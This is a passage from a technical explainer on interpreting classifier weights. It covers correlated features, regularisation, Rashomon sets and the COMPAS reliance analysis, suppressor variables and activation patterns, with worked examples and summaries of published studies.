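In this version, adding or removing a word slightly changes the weights of the others, because the shares in each class have to add up to one. Removing "and" from the vocabulary lowers the weights of "fun", "predictable" and every other remaining word by the same 0.06, so the differences between them stay the same. Numerical features have no shared total, so adding or removing one doesn't change the parameters of the others.

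In the three-feature example, naive Bayes gives features 1 and 2 the same weights as in their own opt-in models, whether or not the other is present. This makes the weights easier to interpret one at a time, but it causes the double counting described earlier, which distorts probabilities as well as lowering accuracy. For an item where features 1 and 2 are both 1.5 and feature 3 is 0.4, halfway between its two class averages, the correct probability of class B is 74%, but naive Bayes gives 88%. O'Connor (2020), in *Logistic Regression Classifiers*, lists avoiding this double counting as an advantage of logistic regression, which does so by learning all the weights jointly.

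### Do people read logistic models correctly?

Dervovic and colleagues tested whether people who work with such models can predict what the models will do. They sent a questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own bank, JP Morgan. Forty-six people responded, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 36 who had successfully completed some training questions and answered more than 35% of the test scenarios.

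In each of the six test scenarios, respondents saw the weights of two small models with two features each, an input, and both models' outputs. They were then shown a change to one feature and asked whether each output would rise or fall, and by roughly how much: 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or "don't know". One model was a logistic regression, and the other was a linearised version of it, in which the probability changes in a straight line with the score. The questionnaire didn't identify either model.

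Participants predicted the direction of the change slightly better for the linearised model, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 16 percentage points for the difference. The small difference is unsurprising, because the sign of the weight gives the direction in both models. The difference was much larger for the size of the change, at 23 to 50 points. Most answers for the linearised model were correct, while for the logistic model the most common answer was "don't know", followed by wrong answers, and only a few were correct. Even so, most participants found neither model easier to reason about, 13 preferred the linearised one, and only one preferred the logistic regression.

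The result is good evidence that people can't estimate changes in probability by looking at logistic weights. It is weaker evidence that experts misunderstand logistic regression, since nobody had told them they were looking at one, and the instructions encouraged them to use intuition over calculation. The answer options also favoured the linearised model. In two scenarios, the same feature rose by 3.455 in the same pair of models. The linearised output rose by 0.20 both times, which was one of the options. The logistic output rose by 0.13 in one scenario and 0.17 in the other, and participants had to choose the nearest option.

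Dervovic and colleagues propose using the linearised model in practice. It needs no retraining:

probability = 0.5 + score / 5.2, cut off at 0 and 1

They prove that this is the closest three-line approximation to the logistic curve, measured by squared error. Dividing each weight by 5.2 then gives a change in probability. The weight of 1.61 becomes 0.31, which would take Alice from 10% to 41% and Bob from 25% to 56%. The linearised weights still depend on the units, the reference categories and the penalty, because the method changes only the last step, from score to probability.

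The method reduced ranking accuracy only slightly on 24 credit and bankruptcy datasets. Plain logistic regression lost none, but on seven of the datasets its ranking accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing, so it had no accuracy to lose there. Two kinds of more flexible additive model, which performed far better, lost about 0.003. The method distorted the estimated probabilities more. The cut-offs turn every risk below about 7% into 0 and every risk above about 93% into 1. On data from the lender Lending Club, the flexible models then gave more than 80% of applicants a risk of exactly 0 or 1. Dervovic and colleagues advise against the method where the difference between a risk of 97% and one of 99.99% matters.

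## How correlated features shift each other's weights

In the three-feature example, features 1 and 2 each have a weight of 0.53. If an analyst deletes feature 1 and retrains the classifier, the weight of feature 2 rises to 1.00, even though the values of feature 2 have not changed. Its average is still 1 higher in class B, and it still classifies 69.1% of items correctly by itself.

The rise follows from the weight formula, in which the weights times the covariance matrix have to give back the mean differences. For feature 2 this means 0.526 + 0.9 × 0.526 = 1, so almost half of the total comes from feature 1 through the correlation. Without feature 1, the weight of feature 2 has to make up the whole amount. For any two features with variance 1, correlation ρ and mean differences d₁ and d₂, the weights are

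w₁ = (d₁ − ρd₂) / (1 − ρ²)

w₂ = (d₂ − ρd₁) / (1 − ρ²)

A feature's weight therefore depends on the other feature's mean difference and on the correlation, as well as on its own mean difference.

### Holding one feature fixed while the other moves

A feature's weight is the change in score when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same, but features 1 and 2 rarely move separately. Within a class, an item whose feature 2 is one unit higher than another's has a feature 1 that is 0.9 higher on average. Its score is therefore higher by an average of 0.526 + 0.9 × 0.526 = 1.00, which is the weight of feature 2 in the model without feature 1. Both weights for feature 2 are correct, but the 1.00 includes the effect of the accompanying change in feature 1, which the 0.526 leaves out.

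The data contain few examples of one feature changing without the other. Among pairs of items from the same class with the same value of feature 2, about 10% differ by more than one unit in feature 1, compared with 48% if the features were independent. At a correlation of 0.99, fewer than one pair in a million differ by that much. The weight then describes the effect of a one-unit change that almost never happens, and the training algorithm has to estimate the weight from much smaller differences.

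### Variance inflation

With so little to go on, the estimated weights become unreliable. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the variance inflation factor:

variance inflation factor of feature j = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of feature j's variance that a linear model can predict from the other features. In a least-squares model, the factor is how many times larger correlation makes the variance of the estimated weight. It is also a good guide for the classifier in the example. The last column of the table gives the true weight of features 1 and 2 when their mean differences stay at 1 and only the correlation between them changes.

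| Correlation | Variance inflation factor | Standard error multiplied by | Weight of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 7.1 | 0.50 |

At a correlation of 0.99, an analyst would need about 50 times as many training examples to estimate a weight as precisely as with independent features. In a linear model, the ablation drop is also multiplied by 1 − R², which makes it smaller. So the features whose removal causes the smallest drop tend to be the ones whose weights are hardest to estimate.

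Suppose an analyst trains the classifier on 200 items. The standard error of each weight is then about 0.39, which is large compared with the true value of 0.53, and one of the two weights will be negative in roughly one sample in six. By the formulas above, w₂ is negative whenever d₂ is less than 0.9 times d₁, so a small shift in the sample means can make it negative. If the mean differences in the sample are 1.05 and 0.92 instead of 1 and 1, the weights are 1.17 and −0.13. A reader might conclude that a high value of feature 2 is a sign of class A, although the feature's average is higher in class B.

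### The sum and the difference

Predictions are much more stable than the weights. To see why, rewrite the part of the score that comes from features 1 and 2:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂) × (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (w₁ − w₂) × (x₁ − x₂)/2

The sum of the weights multiplies the average of the two features, and the difference of the weights multiplies half the gap between them. Within a class, the average has a variance of 0.95 and the half-gap only 0.05, so a training sample gives much more information about the sum than about the difference. With 200 items, the sum is 1.05 with a standard error of 0.19, and the difference is 0 with a standard error of 0.75.

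For the same reason, an error in the difference does little harm. In the next table, the weight of feature 3 stays at 0.80 while the other two weights vary.

| Weight of feature 1 | Weight of feature 2 | Sum | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 74.2% |
| 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 | 73.9% |
| 1.17 | −0.13 | 1.04 | 73.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 65.5% |

Moving 0.53 from one weight to the other costs 0.3 points of accuracy. Taking 0.53 away from both costs 8.7 points.

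Suppose two hospitals train this classifier on their own patients, and features 1 and 2 are two readings of nearly the same thing. One hospital reports that only the first reading matters, and the other reports that only the second does. Their classifiers are equally accurate and agree on about 91% of patients. Both hospitals have estimated only the combined weight of the two readings well, so their conflicting reports don't reflect a real disagreement about medicine.

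### Ridge and lasso on near-copies

Regularisation makes the weights more stable, but how it divides weight between near-copies depends on the penalty. With two exact copies, every split of the same total weight gives the same predictions, so only the penalty can favour one split over another. If the two weights must add up to 1, the ridge penalty is proportional to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for an even split and to 1 if one feature gets all the weight, so ridge splits the weight evenly. The lasso penalty is proportional to 1 for every split without a negative weight, so lasso favours none of these splits over the others.

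With near-copies, small accidents of the sample decide which feature lasso keeps. The weights in the example minimise the quantity ½wᵀΣw − dᵀw, and an analyst can add a penalty to it. Suppose the mean differences in a sample of 200 items are 1.00 for feature 1 and 0.94 for feature 2. A gap of 0.06 is unremarkable, since its standard error is also about 0.06. With the correlation still at 0.9, the results are:

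| Penalty | Weight of feature 1 | Weight of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Ridge, 0.25 × sum of squares | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Lasso, 0.5 × sum of absolute values | 0.50 | 0 |

If the next sample has mean differences of 0.94 and 1.00, the weights swap in every row, and lasso drops feature 1 instead. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) calls this selection highly unstable and points out that all of the correlated features may be of interest. A zero weight under lasso is therefore poor evidence that a feature is irrelevant. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of two spots in a brain scan that carry the same signal. Lasso may arbitrarily pick one, and a map of the weights would then show the other as blank.

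In *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, Zou and Hastie (2005) combined the two penalties to get a model that still drops features but tends to keep or drop strongly correlated ones together, which they call the grouping effect. According to *A Component Lasso* (2013), they also showed that identical features get equal weights and that the correlation between two features limits how far their weights can differ.

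However, equal weights are partly a product of the penalty. *Random lasso* (2011) argues that a ridge penalty pulls the weights of highly correlated features together even when their true effects differ in size or sign. If only one of two near-identical laboratory readings affected the outcome, ridge would still give the other some of the weight. Ridge weights vary less from sample to sample than unpenalised ones, but that stability isn't evidence that the features have equal effects.

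### The Rashomon set

The classifiers with weights (0.53, 0.53), (1.05, 0) and (0, 1.05) are almost equally accurate, so an analyst can't use accuracy to choose which one to interpret. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. The effect also occurs in models without weights, such as decision trees.

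*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) measured how much a ranking of features can change when it is based on one tree instead of many. The study ranked features by leaving each one out, first using only the best tree and then using at least 10,000 near-optimal trees. It compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. On a dataset called "bank", τ was −0.22, so the two rankings were weakly opposed. On "diabetes", it was 0.71. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised τ to 0.64 on "bank" and 0.89 on "diabetes".

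Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose reporting a range over all good models instead of a figure for one of them. The analyst chooses a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The definitions are then:

- Rashomon set: every model in the class whose average loss is at most ε above the reference model's.
- Model reliance: a model's average loss with the feature scrambled, divided by its average loss on intact data. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss.
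- Model class reliance: the lowest and highest model reliance in the Rashomon set.

Suppose that in the three-feature example the loss is the error rate, and we accept every linear classifier within 0.6 percentage points of the best accuracy. Reliance on feature 1 is 1.00 for the classifier that gives it no weight, 1.17 for the best classifier, and 1.65 for the one with weights of 1.17 and −0.13. Reliance therefore ranges at least from 1.00 to 1.65 across the accepted classifiers, and we can't infer the width of this range from the best classifier alone.

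Feature 3 is different, because every good classifier has to use it. Scrambling a feature turns it into noise, so a classifier with feature 3 scrambled can't beat the best classifier built without feature 3. For any model in the set,

rise in loss from scrambling ≥ ablation drop − ε

The ablation drop for feature 3 is 4.6 points, so every classifier within 0.6 points of the best must lose at least 4.0 points when feature 3 is scrambled. The drop for feature 1 is only 0.3 points, which is less than the 0.6-point margin, so the formula doesn't guarantee any loss for that feature.

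Separate ranges can still mislead when features are correlated. The ranges for features 1 and 2 both start at 1.00 because a good classifier can ignore either one, but it can't ignore both, since performance drops by 8.7 points without the pair. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2020) instead records each good model's reliance on all features together, as one point in a space with a dimension for each feature. Plotting reliance on two features against each other shows whether they can replace one another. If they can, the cloud of points slopes downwards, because models that rely less on one feature rely more on the other.

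### Race and sex in a recidivism score

Fisher and colleagues developed the range partly to study COMPAS, a proprietary model they could not inspect. Courts in the United States have used its scores to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Critics worry that it relies on race through proxies, although race is not one of its inputs. Fisher and colleagues took public records of 3,373 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and trained models to reproduce each person's COMPAS score for violent reoffending. They trained the models on 500 defendants and measured reliance on the rest. The models were flexible curves fitted with a penalty, the loss was squared error, and the tolerance was about 10% of the loss.

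| Features scrambled together | Reliance of the reference model | Range over all good models | 95% confidence interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Scrambling race and sex raises the error of any good model in the class by at most 56%, and some good models don't use these features at all. Every good model relies heavily on age, criminal history and the type of charge. Testing a single model could not have established either result. The reference model's error rises by 9%, which shows only that one way of reproducing the score makes little use of race and sex. Retraining without them lowered the error by 6%, but that doesn't limit how much another good model might rely on them.

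To apply the range to COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues must assume that at least one good model in their class relies on these features, or on unmeasured proxies for them, as much as COMPAS does. They conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest one, and are less important than the other three features. The comparison is fairly convincing but not conclusive, since the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. The grouping also matters, because any influence of race that works through criminal history counts towards the second group in the table. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that prior convictions may act as a proxy for race where the police arrest some groups more often than others.

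Using a range also reduces precision. In simulations with known answers, Fisher and colleagues found that confidence intervals for the range were about two to four times as wide as ordinary intervals, which come from retraining one model on many resamples. When the true relationship was moderately curved and the models were straight lines, the intervals for the range remained valid, while the ordinary ones began to fail. With stronger curvature, both failed. A range covers only the models in the chosen class, and raising the tolerance never narrows it.

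### From a range to a distribution

The Rashomon set itself depends on the sample. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 resamples from an artificial dataset of 124 examples and found every good decision tree for each. Some resamples had ten good trees and others had more than ten thousand. They measured importance as the increase in loss after scrambling a feature's values, so zero meant no reliance. Across the good trees, one feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. Whether an analyst judged that feature essential to a good tree would therefore depend on the resample.

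Their remedy is to average over resamples. For feature j and any level of importance k, the Rashomon Importance Distribution is

RIDⱼ(k) = average over resamples of the share of good models whose importance for feature j is at most k

The result is a full distribution, from which an analyst can calculate an average or an interval. Each resample counts equally, no matter how many good models it has. On four artificial datasets, intervals from this distribution contained a feature's importance in the true formula in 95% of tests. Every competing method almost always missed this value for at least one feature.

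Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that predict whether an infected human cell has a high HIV load, using 14,614 cells and the 100 most predictive measurements. The gene LINC00486, which nobody had linked to HIV, ranked first. On average across 738 resamples, its importance was above zero in 78.4% of good trees. Most good trees therefore use the gene, which is a sensible reason to study it first. However, the range of its importance included zero in 96.2% of the resamples, so Donnelly and colleagues go too far in treating the 78.4% as strong evidence that good models need the gene.

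Near-copies remain a problem for this method. If two genes carry the same information and each appears in half of the good trees, both will look less important than an equally informative gene with no copy. The distribution describes how commonly good models rely on a feature, which depends on how many substitutes the feature has.

The best substitute may also be missing from the data. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, extend the approach to this case. Suppose loan default depends on income, which a bank's file doesn't record. Among people with the same income, the true risk is some function of the recorded features alone. If each of these functions predicts reasonably well for the whole file, they all belong to a Rashomon set with a wide enough tolerance, and the range over that set covers them. The method then widens the range to allow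 for sampling error and for differences between income groups. The analyst has to set the tolerance and the allowance for group differences from outside knowledge, since the file has no data on income.

They applied this to credit records from the company FICO, where the most powerful feature is a risk score that banks often buy from outside agencies. The best decision tree was 71% accurate, and every near-optimal tree relied on the score. When the tolerance was loosened to include trees with 68% accuracy, some trees did not rely on it. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other, more interpretable features could easily replace the score. The calculation supports that possibility, but it doesn't identify such a feature or show that one exists. It does establish that "every good model uses this score" holds only if the records leave out little of importance.

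Computing a whole Rashomon set is a hard search problem, and until recently researchers could do it for only a few kinds of model. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, use graphics processors to collect all near-optimal choices of features for linear models limited to a fixed number of features. These models include logistic regression, so the approach now extends to the classifiers whose weights people read most often.

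### Adding up a group's contributions

If the data determine the sum of two weights but not the difference, an analyst can report the sum. For features on the same scale that works directly. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features*, give a more general version. In a generalized additive model, each feature contributes to the score through its own curve, fⱼ(xⱼ), and the model adds up the contributions. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. With each curve centred on zero, they define

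importance of feature j = average of |fⱼ(xⱼ)|

importance of group G = average of |sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) over the features in G|

The method adds the contributions within each item before taking the absolute value, so a group's importance can't exceed the sum of its members' importances. The table applies these definitions to three of the nearly equivalent classifiers from the example. Feature 3 has an importance of 0.69 in all three.

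| Weights of features 1 and 2 | Importance of feature 1 | Importance of feature 2 | Importance of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 and 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 1.05 and 0 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 1.17 and −0.13 | 1.05 | 0.12 | 0.94 |

The importance of the pair hardly changes, even though the importance of each feature varies widely. In the first classifier, feature 3 is more important than either feature 1 or feature 2 alone, but less important than the two together. Unlike group ablation, the method needs no retraining, so an analyst can define the groups after training and let them overlap.

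Bosschieter and colleagues used it to study symptoms of depression in 521 people aged 12 to 18 over 1,396 visits. The model had 154 features in nine groups, including sleep, personality, and brain activity. The most important single feature was emotional stability, a personality trait. The most important group was life events and trauma, although only five of its features were among the top 20. Many of the group's measurements overlap, such as counts of different kinds of stressful events, so each one had only a small share of the group's importance.

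In their other case study, they predicted death within 90 days of a hip replacement, using records of 105,336 patients in Pennsylvania. The group of community features, which included local income, education and internet access, was about eight times as important as the patient's race, and more important than age and sex combined. But the software they used tends to divide a shared signal evenly among correlated features. If race correlates with several community features, most of the signal they share would go to the community group. A small figure for race therefore doesn't show that race carries little information about the outcome.

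The method does not show which features within a group matter, and its results depend on how the analyst defines the groups. It also measures how much a group changes the score, which can differ from how much the group improves predictions. In the depression study, a model trained on only the top three groups was almost as accurate as one trained on all nine. The other six had substantial importance in the full model, but they mostly repeated information from the top three.

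Contributions with opposite signs cause a more serious failure. Bosschieter and colleagues built a dataset in which z is x plus a small random amount, and the label is whether x is greater than z. The model predicted the label almost perfectly. But x pushes the score up and z pushes it down, and since their values are always close, their contributions nearly cancel when summed. The importance of the pair was lower than that of either feature alone, and it approached zero as the correlation approached 1, even though the label depends on the difference between the two features.

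## Large weights on features that carry no signal

Suppose that feature 2 in the three-feature example had the same average in both classes and everything else stayed as it was. A classifier trained on feature 2 alone would then be right only half the time. Yet the formula for two correlated features gives it a large weight:

w₂ = (0 − 0.9 × 1) / (1 − 0.9²) = −4.74

The weight of feature 1 rises about tenfold, from 0.53 to 5.26. Accuracy rises to 88.8%, from 74.2% when feature 2 carried information of its own.

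A feature like this, called a suppressor, carries no information about the label by itself but helps the classifier by cancelling noise in another feature. Here feature 2 shares most of the random variation in feature 1, so subtracting it makes the difference between the classes easier to see. The negative weights in the last section came from chance patterns in the sample and shrink as the data grow, but the −4.74 would not shrink because it is the correct weight.

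### Two cases from brain research

Suppressors can mislead neuroscientists who read a classifier's weights as a brain map, the practice that Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use small artificial cases to show how. In the first, one sensor records a brain signal mixed with a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the disturbance:

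x₁ = signal + disturbance

x₂ = disturbance

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. On a map of these weights, the signal would appear equally strong at both sensors. The two weights show only that at least one of the sensors picks up the signal. The same can happen with one sensor read at two times. A classifier that detects the response to a stimulus may give a large weight to the activity before the stimulus, because that activity serves as a baseline to subtract.

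In the second case, x₁ averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while x₂ averages 0 in both. Within each class, x₁ has a variance of 1.02, x₂ has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30, which is a correlation of −0.77. The mean differences are 3 and 0, so the formula w = Σ⁻¹d gives

w₁ = 0.15 × 3 / 0.063 = 7.14

w₂ = 0.30 × 3 / 0.063 = 14.29

where 0.063 is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30². Only the ratio matters for the decision, so the classifier can use the score x₁ + 2x₂ and pick a class by its sign. The feature with no signal gets twice the weight of the other.

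The weight on x₂ is 2 because of how the features vary together. Within a class, an item whose x₂ is 0.1 above average has an x₁ 0.2 below average, and adding 2x₂ cancels the difference. This leaves the average scores of the two classes at 1.5 and −1.5 but reduces the variance around them from 1.02 to 0.42. Accuracy is 99.0% with both features.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the label | 0.83 | 0 |
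| Accuracy of a classifier trained on it alone | 93.1% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy of a classifier retrained without it | 50.0% | 93.1% |
| Accuracy of the fixed classifier after shuffling it | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| Relative weight | 1 | 2 |
| Relative weight × standard deviation | 1.81 | 0.77 |

(In the sample that Haufe and colleagues drew, x₂ had a correlation of 0.04 with the label, by chance. The combined score had a correlation of 0.92.)

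x₂ is worthless in an opt-in model, but ablation, shuffling and the weight all show that the classifier needs it. The table for reading paired results lists this combination, a low score alone and a high score on removal, under suppressors.

x₂ has twice the weight of x₁ partly because of their units. After scaling, it has less than half the weight of x₁, as the last row of the table shows. When there are only two features and one carries no signal, the suppressor's scaled weight can never exceed the other feature's, but with more features it can. For example, if two sensors picked up the same signal and the same strong disturbance, they would split the positive weight, and the suppressor could have the largest scaled weight.

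### Turning weights into activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues attribute the problem to classifiers being backward models, which work back from the measurements to whatever produced them. A classifier's weights describe how to extract the signal. Someone reading a brain map wants to know how strongly the signal shows up in each measurement, which a forward model describes. There is a simple way to convert a linear classifier into a forward model.

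Measure every feature and the score from their averages, and write each feature as

xⱼ = aⱼ × score + remainder

The remainder must be uncorrelated with the score, so that aⱼ captures the whole linear relationship between the two. Taking the covariance of both sides with the score removes the remainder and leaves

covariance of xⱼ with the score = aⱼ × variance of the score

The score is itself a weighted sum of the features, so its covariance with xⱼ is the sum of xⱼ's covariances with all the features, each multiplied by that feature's weight. For all features at once,

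a = Σₓw / variance of the score

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix over the items of both classes together. The list of values a is the activation pattern, and Haufe and colleagues prove that no other forward model meets the requirement.

In the second case, pooling the classes raises the variance of x₁ to 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27 and leaves the other entries unchanged. With weights of 1 and 2, the covariances with the score are

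x₁: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

x₂: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The variance of the score is also 2.67, so the activation pattern is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. On average, an item that scores one point higher has an x₁ one unit higher and the same x₂.

To test this with many features, Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 sensors in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a disturbance appeared in the upper left and upper right. The data were 10% signal, 60% disturbance and 30% noise. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each, trained logistic regressions on them, and compared the weights and the activation patterns with the true map of the signal.

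| Penalty on the weights | Correlation of the weights with the true map |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| Lasso | 0.65 |
| Ridge | 0.76 |

The activation patterns of all three classifiers had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true map. Every classifier also had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were stable from one dataset to the next, so they would have passed a significance test. Regularisation helped in this simulation, but it didn't remove the large weights in that corner. It penalises the weights, and a classifier with few non-zero weights can still need a suppressor among them.

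Nobody knows the true map for real recordings, but researchers can partly check an estimated map against physics, because an electrical source at one point in the brain produces a smooth field across the scalp. Haufe and colleagues separated a five-minute recording from 59 electrodes into components and fitted a single source to each of the five strongest rhythms. The fields of these sources correlated with the activation patterns at 0.96 or more, but with the weights at 0.56 or less.

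### What an activation pattern leaves out

The derivation requires a linear score, and covariance captures only linear relationships. A feature with the same average in both classes but more variation in one could be useful to a flexible classifier, even though its activation pattern would be zero.

The pattern also depends on how well the classifier extracts the signal. Suppose a classifier in the second case used x₁ alone. Its score would still contain the disturbance, and the activation pattern would be 1 for x₁ and −0.09 for x₂, the suppressor, even though the classifier ignores x₂. Haufe and colleagues therefore suggest checking a classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

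More generally, an activation pattern doesn't describe the classifier's computation. One of the nearly equivalent classifiers in the last section had weights of 1.05 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. Its activation pattern gives feature 2 a value 93% as large as feature 1's, because the two features rise and fall together. Yet feature 2's weight of 0 means that the classifier's output wouldn't change if the second sensor broke.

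For the best linear classifier in these examples, the activation pattern is proportional to the differences between the class averages, so an analyst could calculate it without training a classifier. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that for any least-squares classifier, the pattern adds nothing to an analysis of one feature at a time. With regularisation or another loss, the pattern can differ from the result of that analysis, but it still resembles an opt-in score much more than a weight.

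### Tests with known suppressors

Researchers can use artificial data to check whether suppressors mislead other explanation methods. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, used the same arrangement of corners in images of 8 × 8 pixels. They count a pixel as important only if it is statistically dependent on the label, so any importance a method assigns to the right half of an image is an error. At each of five signal strengths, they generated 100 sets of 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for testing. At the highest strength, where the signal made up 8% of the mix, logistic regression classified the images almost perfectly.

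They scored each method by its ranking accuracy, here the share of pairs in which a pixel with signal ranked above a pixel without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Shuffling levelled off at about 0.6, as did LIME, a popular method that approximates a model near one item with a linear model and reads off the linear model's weights. The activation pattern approached 1. Shuffling even gave the corner with only disturbance more importance than the corner with only signal.

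Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since shuffling picks out few pixels and loses points for the signal pixels it misses. A second score that mostly ignores missed pixels narrowed the gap but ranked the methods similarly. Wilming and colleagues built each image by multiplying the label by a fixed map and adding noise. The activation pattern estimates that map, so its success is less informative than the failures of the other methods.

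Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, replaced simulation with exact formulas. In their problem the label is 1 or −1, x₁ is the label plus noise, and x₂ is noise alone. The noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the best weights are

w₁ = α and w₂ = −α × c × s₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (cs₁/s₂)²)

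Shuffling x₂ then raises the squared error by 2α²c²s₁². This is twice the squared weight times the variance of x₂, as in the earlier result for least-squares models, so the suppressor has positive shuffling importance whenever its weight isn't zero. The table uses a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5.

| Method | x₁ | x₂, the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.70 | −0.71 |
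| Rise in squared error when replaced by zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Rise in squared error when shuffled | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Covariance with the score within a class | 0.20 | 0 |

LIME, several versions of the Shapley value, and most of the other methods they studied also give x₂ some importance. The methods that give it zero importance all use the correlations in the data. One, for example, averages the score over items that share a value of x₂ and checks whether this average changes with x₂. Most of the methods that fail change x₂ while holding x₁ fixed.

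A counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change to an item that would reverse the decision, has the same problem. For an item from the second brain case with x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0, the nearest point on the boundary is x₁ = 1.2 and x₂ = −0.6, so the explanation changes the suppressor twice as much as the informative feature. This correctly shows how to change the classifier's output, but if the label were a disease, lowering x₂ would not help the patient.

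Deletion tests, such as those used to evaluate saliency methods, can't reveal these errors. As Wilming and colleagues point out, deleting a suppressor lowers accuracy, so a method scores better on these tests if it ranks the suppressor highly.

### Extending the correction to non-linear models

A neural network has no single list of weights to convert. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes PatternLocal, which makes the conversion separately for each item. It first fits a linear approximation to the model around the item, as LIME does. It then takes the training examples near the item, calculates the approximation's score for each, and divides each feature's covariance with that score by the score's variance. An optional penalty keeps the estimate stable when few examples are nearby.

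Their smallest test has three hidden variables: two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance, d. The features are

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

and the label is the sign of s₁ × s₂. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which cancels the disturbance. Near an item with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 3, the slopes of that product are 3 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and −2 for x₃, so a local linear method gives the suppressor more importance than x₂. Converting the slopes with the covariances of the features gives 3, 1 and 0.

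The exact zero depends on using covariances from the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the features hardly correlate, and the conversion returns the original slopes. If the three hidden variables each have a variance of 1 and the neighbourhood is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the converted values are in the ratio 4 : 2 : −1, so the suppressor's share is much smaller than before but not zero. An analyst therefore has to choose between an explanation that is truly local and one that fully removes the suppressor.

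Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, whose classes differ in small Tetris-like block shapes. In some versions they smoothed the background noise, so background pixels correlated with the shape and became suppressors. They considered only classifiers with at least 90% accuracy. PatternLocal came closest to the true shapes when the label depended on a combination of two shapes. When the shapes also moved and rotated against smoothed noise, it beat the other explanation methods, but two simple edge-detection filters did as well or better.

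An edge filter does not use the classifier, so a good score on this benchmark shows that a method finds the shapes but not necessarily that it explains the classifier. However, the filters failed on a second test set of brain scans with artificial lesions, where the edges are less sharp and PatternLocal still located the lesions reasonably well. For both test sets, Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings against the known answers on separate validation images. This makes the comparison fair, but users with real data have no known answers to tune against. PatternLocal also needs training examples close to each item, with features that mean the same thing across examples. This is realistic for standardised medical scans but much less so for ordinary photographs.

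### Evidence that large false weights are uncommon

All of these tests use data designed to contain strong suppressors. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the original examples covered only weak signals. They took a five-minute resting recording from electrodes implanted in the brain of a patient with epilepsy, kept 38 channels, cut the recording into short trials, and labelled these A or B at random. They then added an artificial signal to some channels in the A trials, so the noise and its correlations were real and the location of the signal was known. They varied the signal's strength from 1 to 8 times the background noise and its spread from 2 channels to all 38.

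They trained two kinds of linear classifier and ranked the channels by their weights. Channels without signal got misleadingly high ranks only when the signal was weak, and in most settings they were unlikely to reach the top ten. Averaged over all settings, the similarity between the weights and the true signal was 0.84 for one classifier and 0.72 for the other, where 1 is a perfect match. Testing each channel separately produced false positives when the signal was strong.

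This is useful evidence that a large weight often marks a signal, but it comes mainly from stronger or more widespread signals. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda report that in real recordings of this kind, typically 2% to 20% of channels respond to a given condition. That is at most eight of 38, so a classifier that gives every channel some weight must put at least two channels without signal in its top ten. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda also used a single patient and placed the signal without regard to how the noise was arranged.

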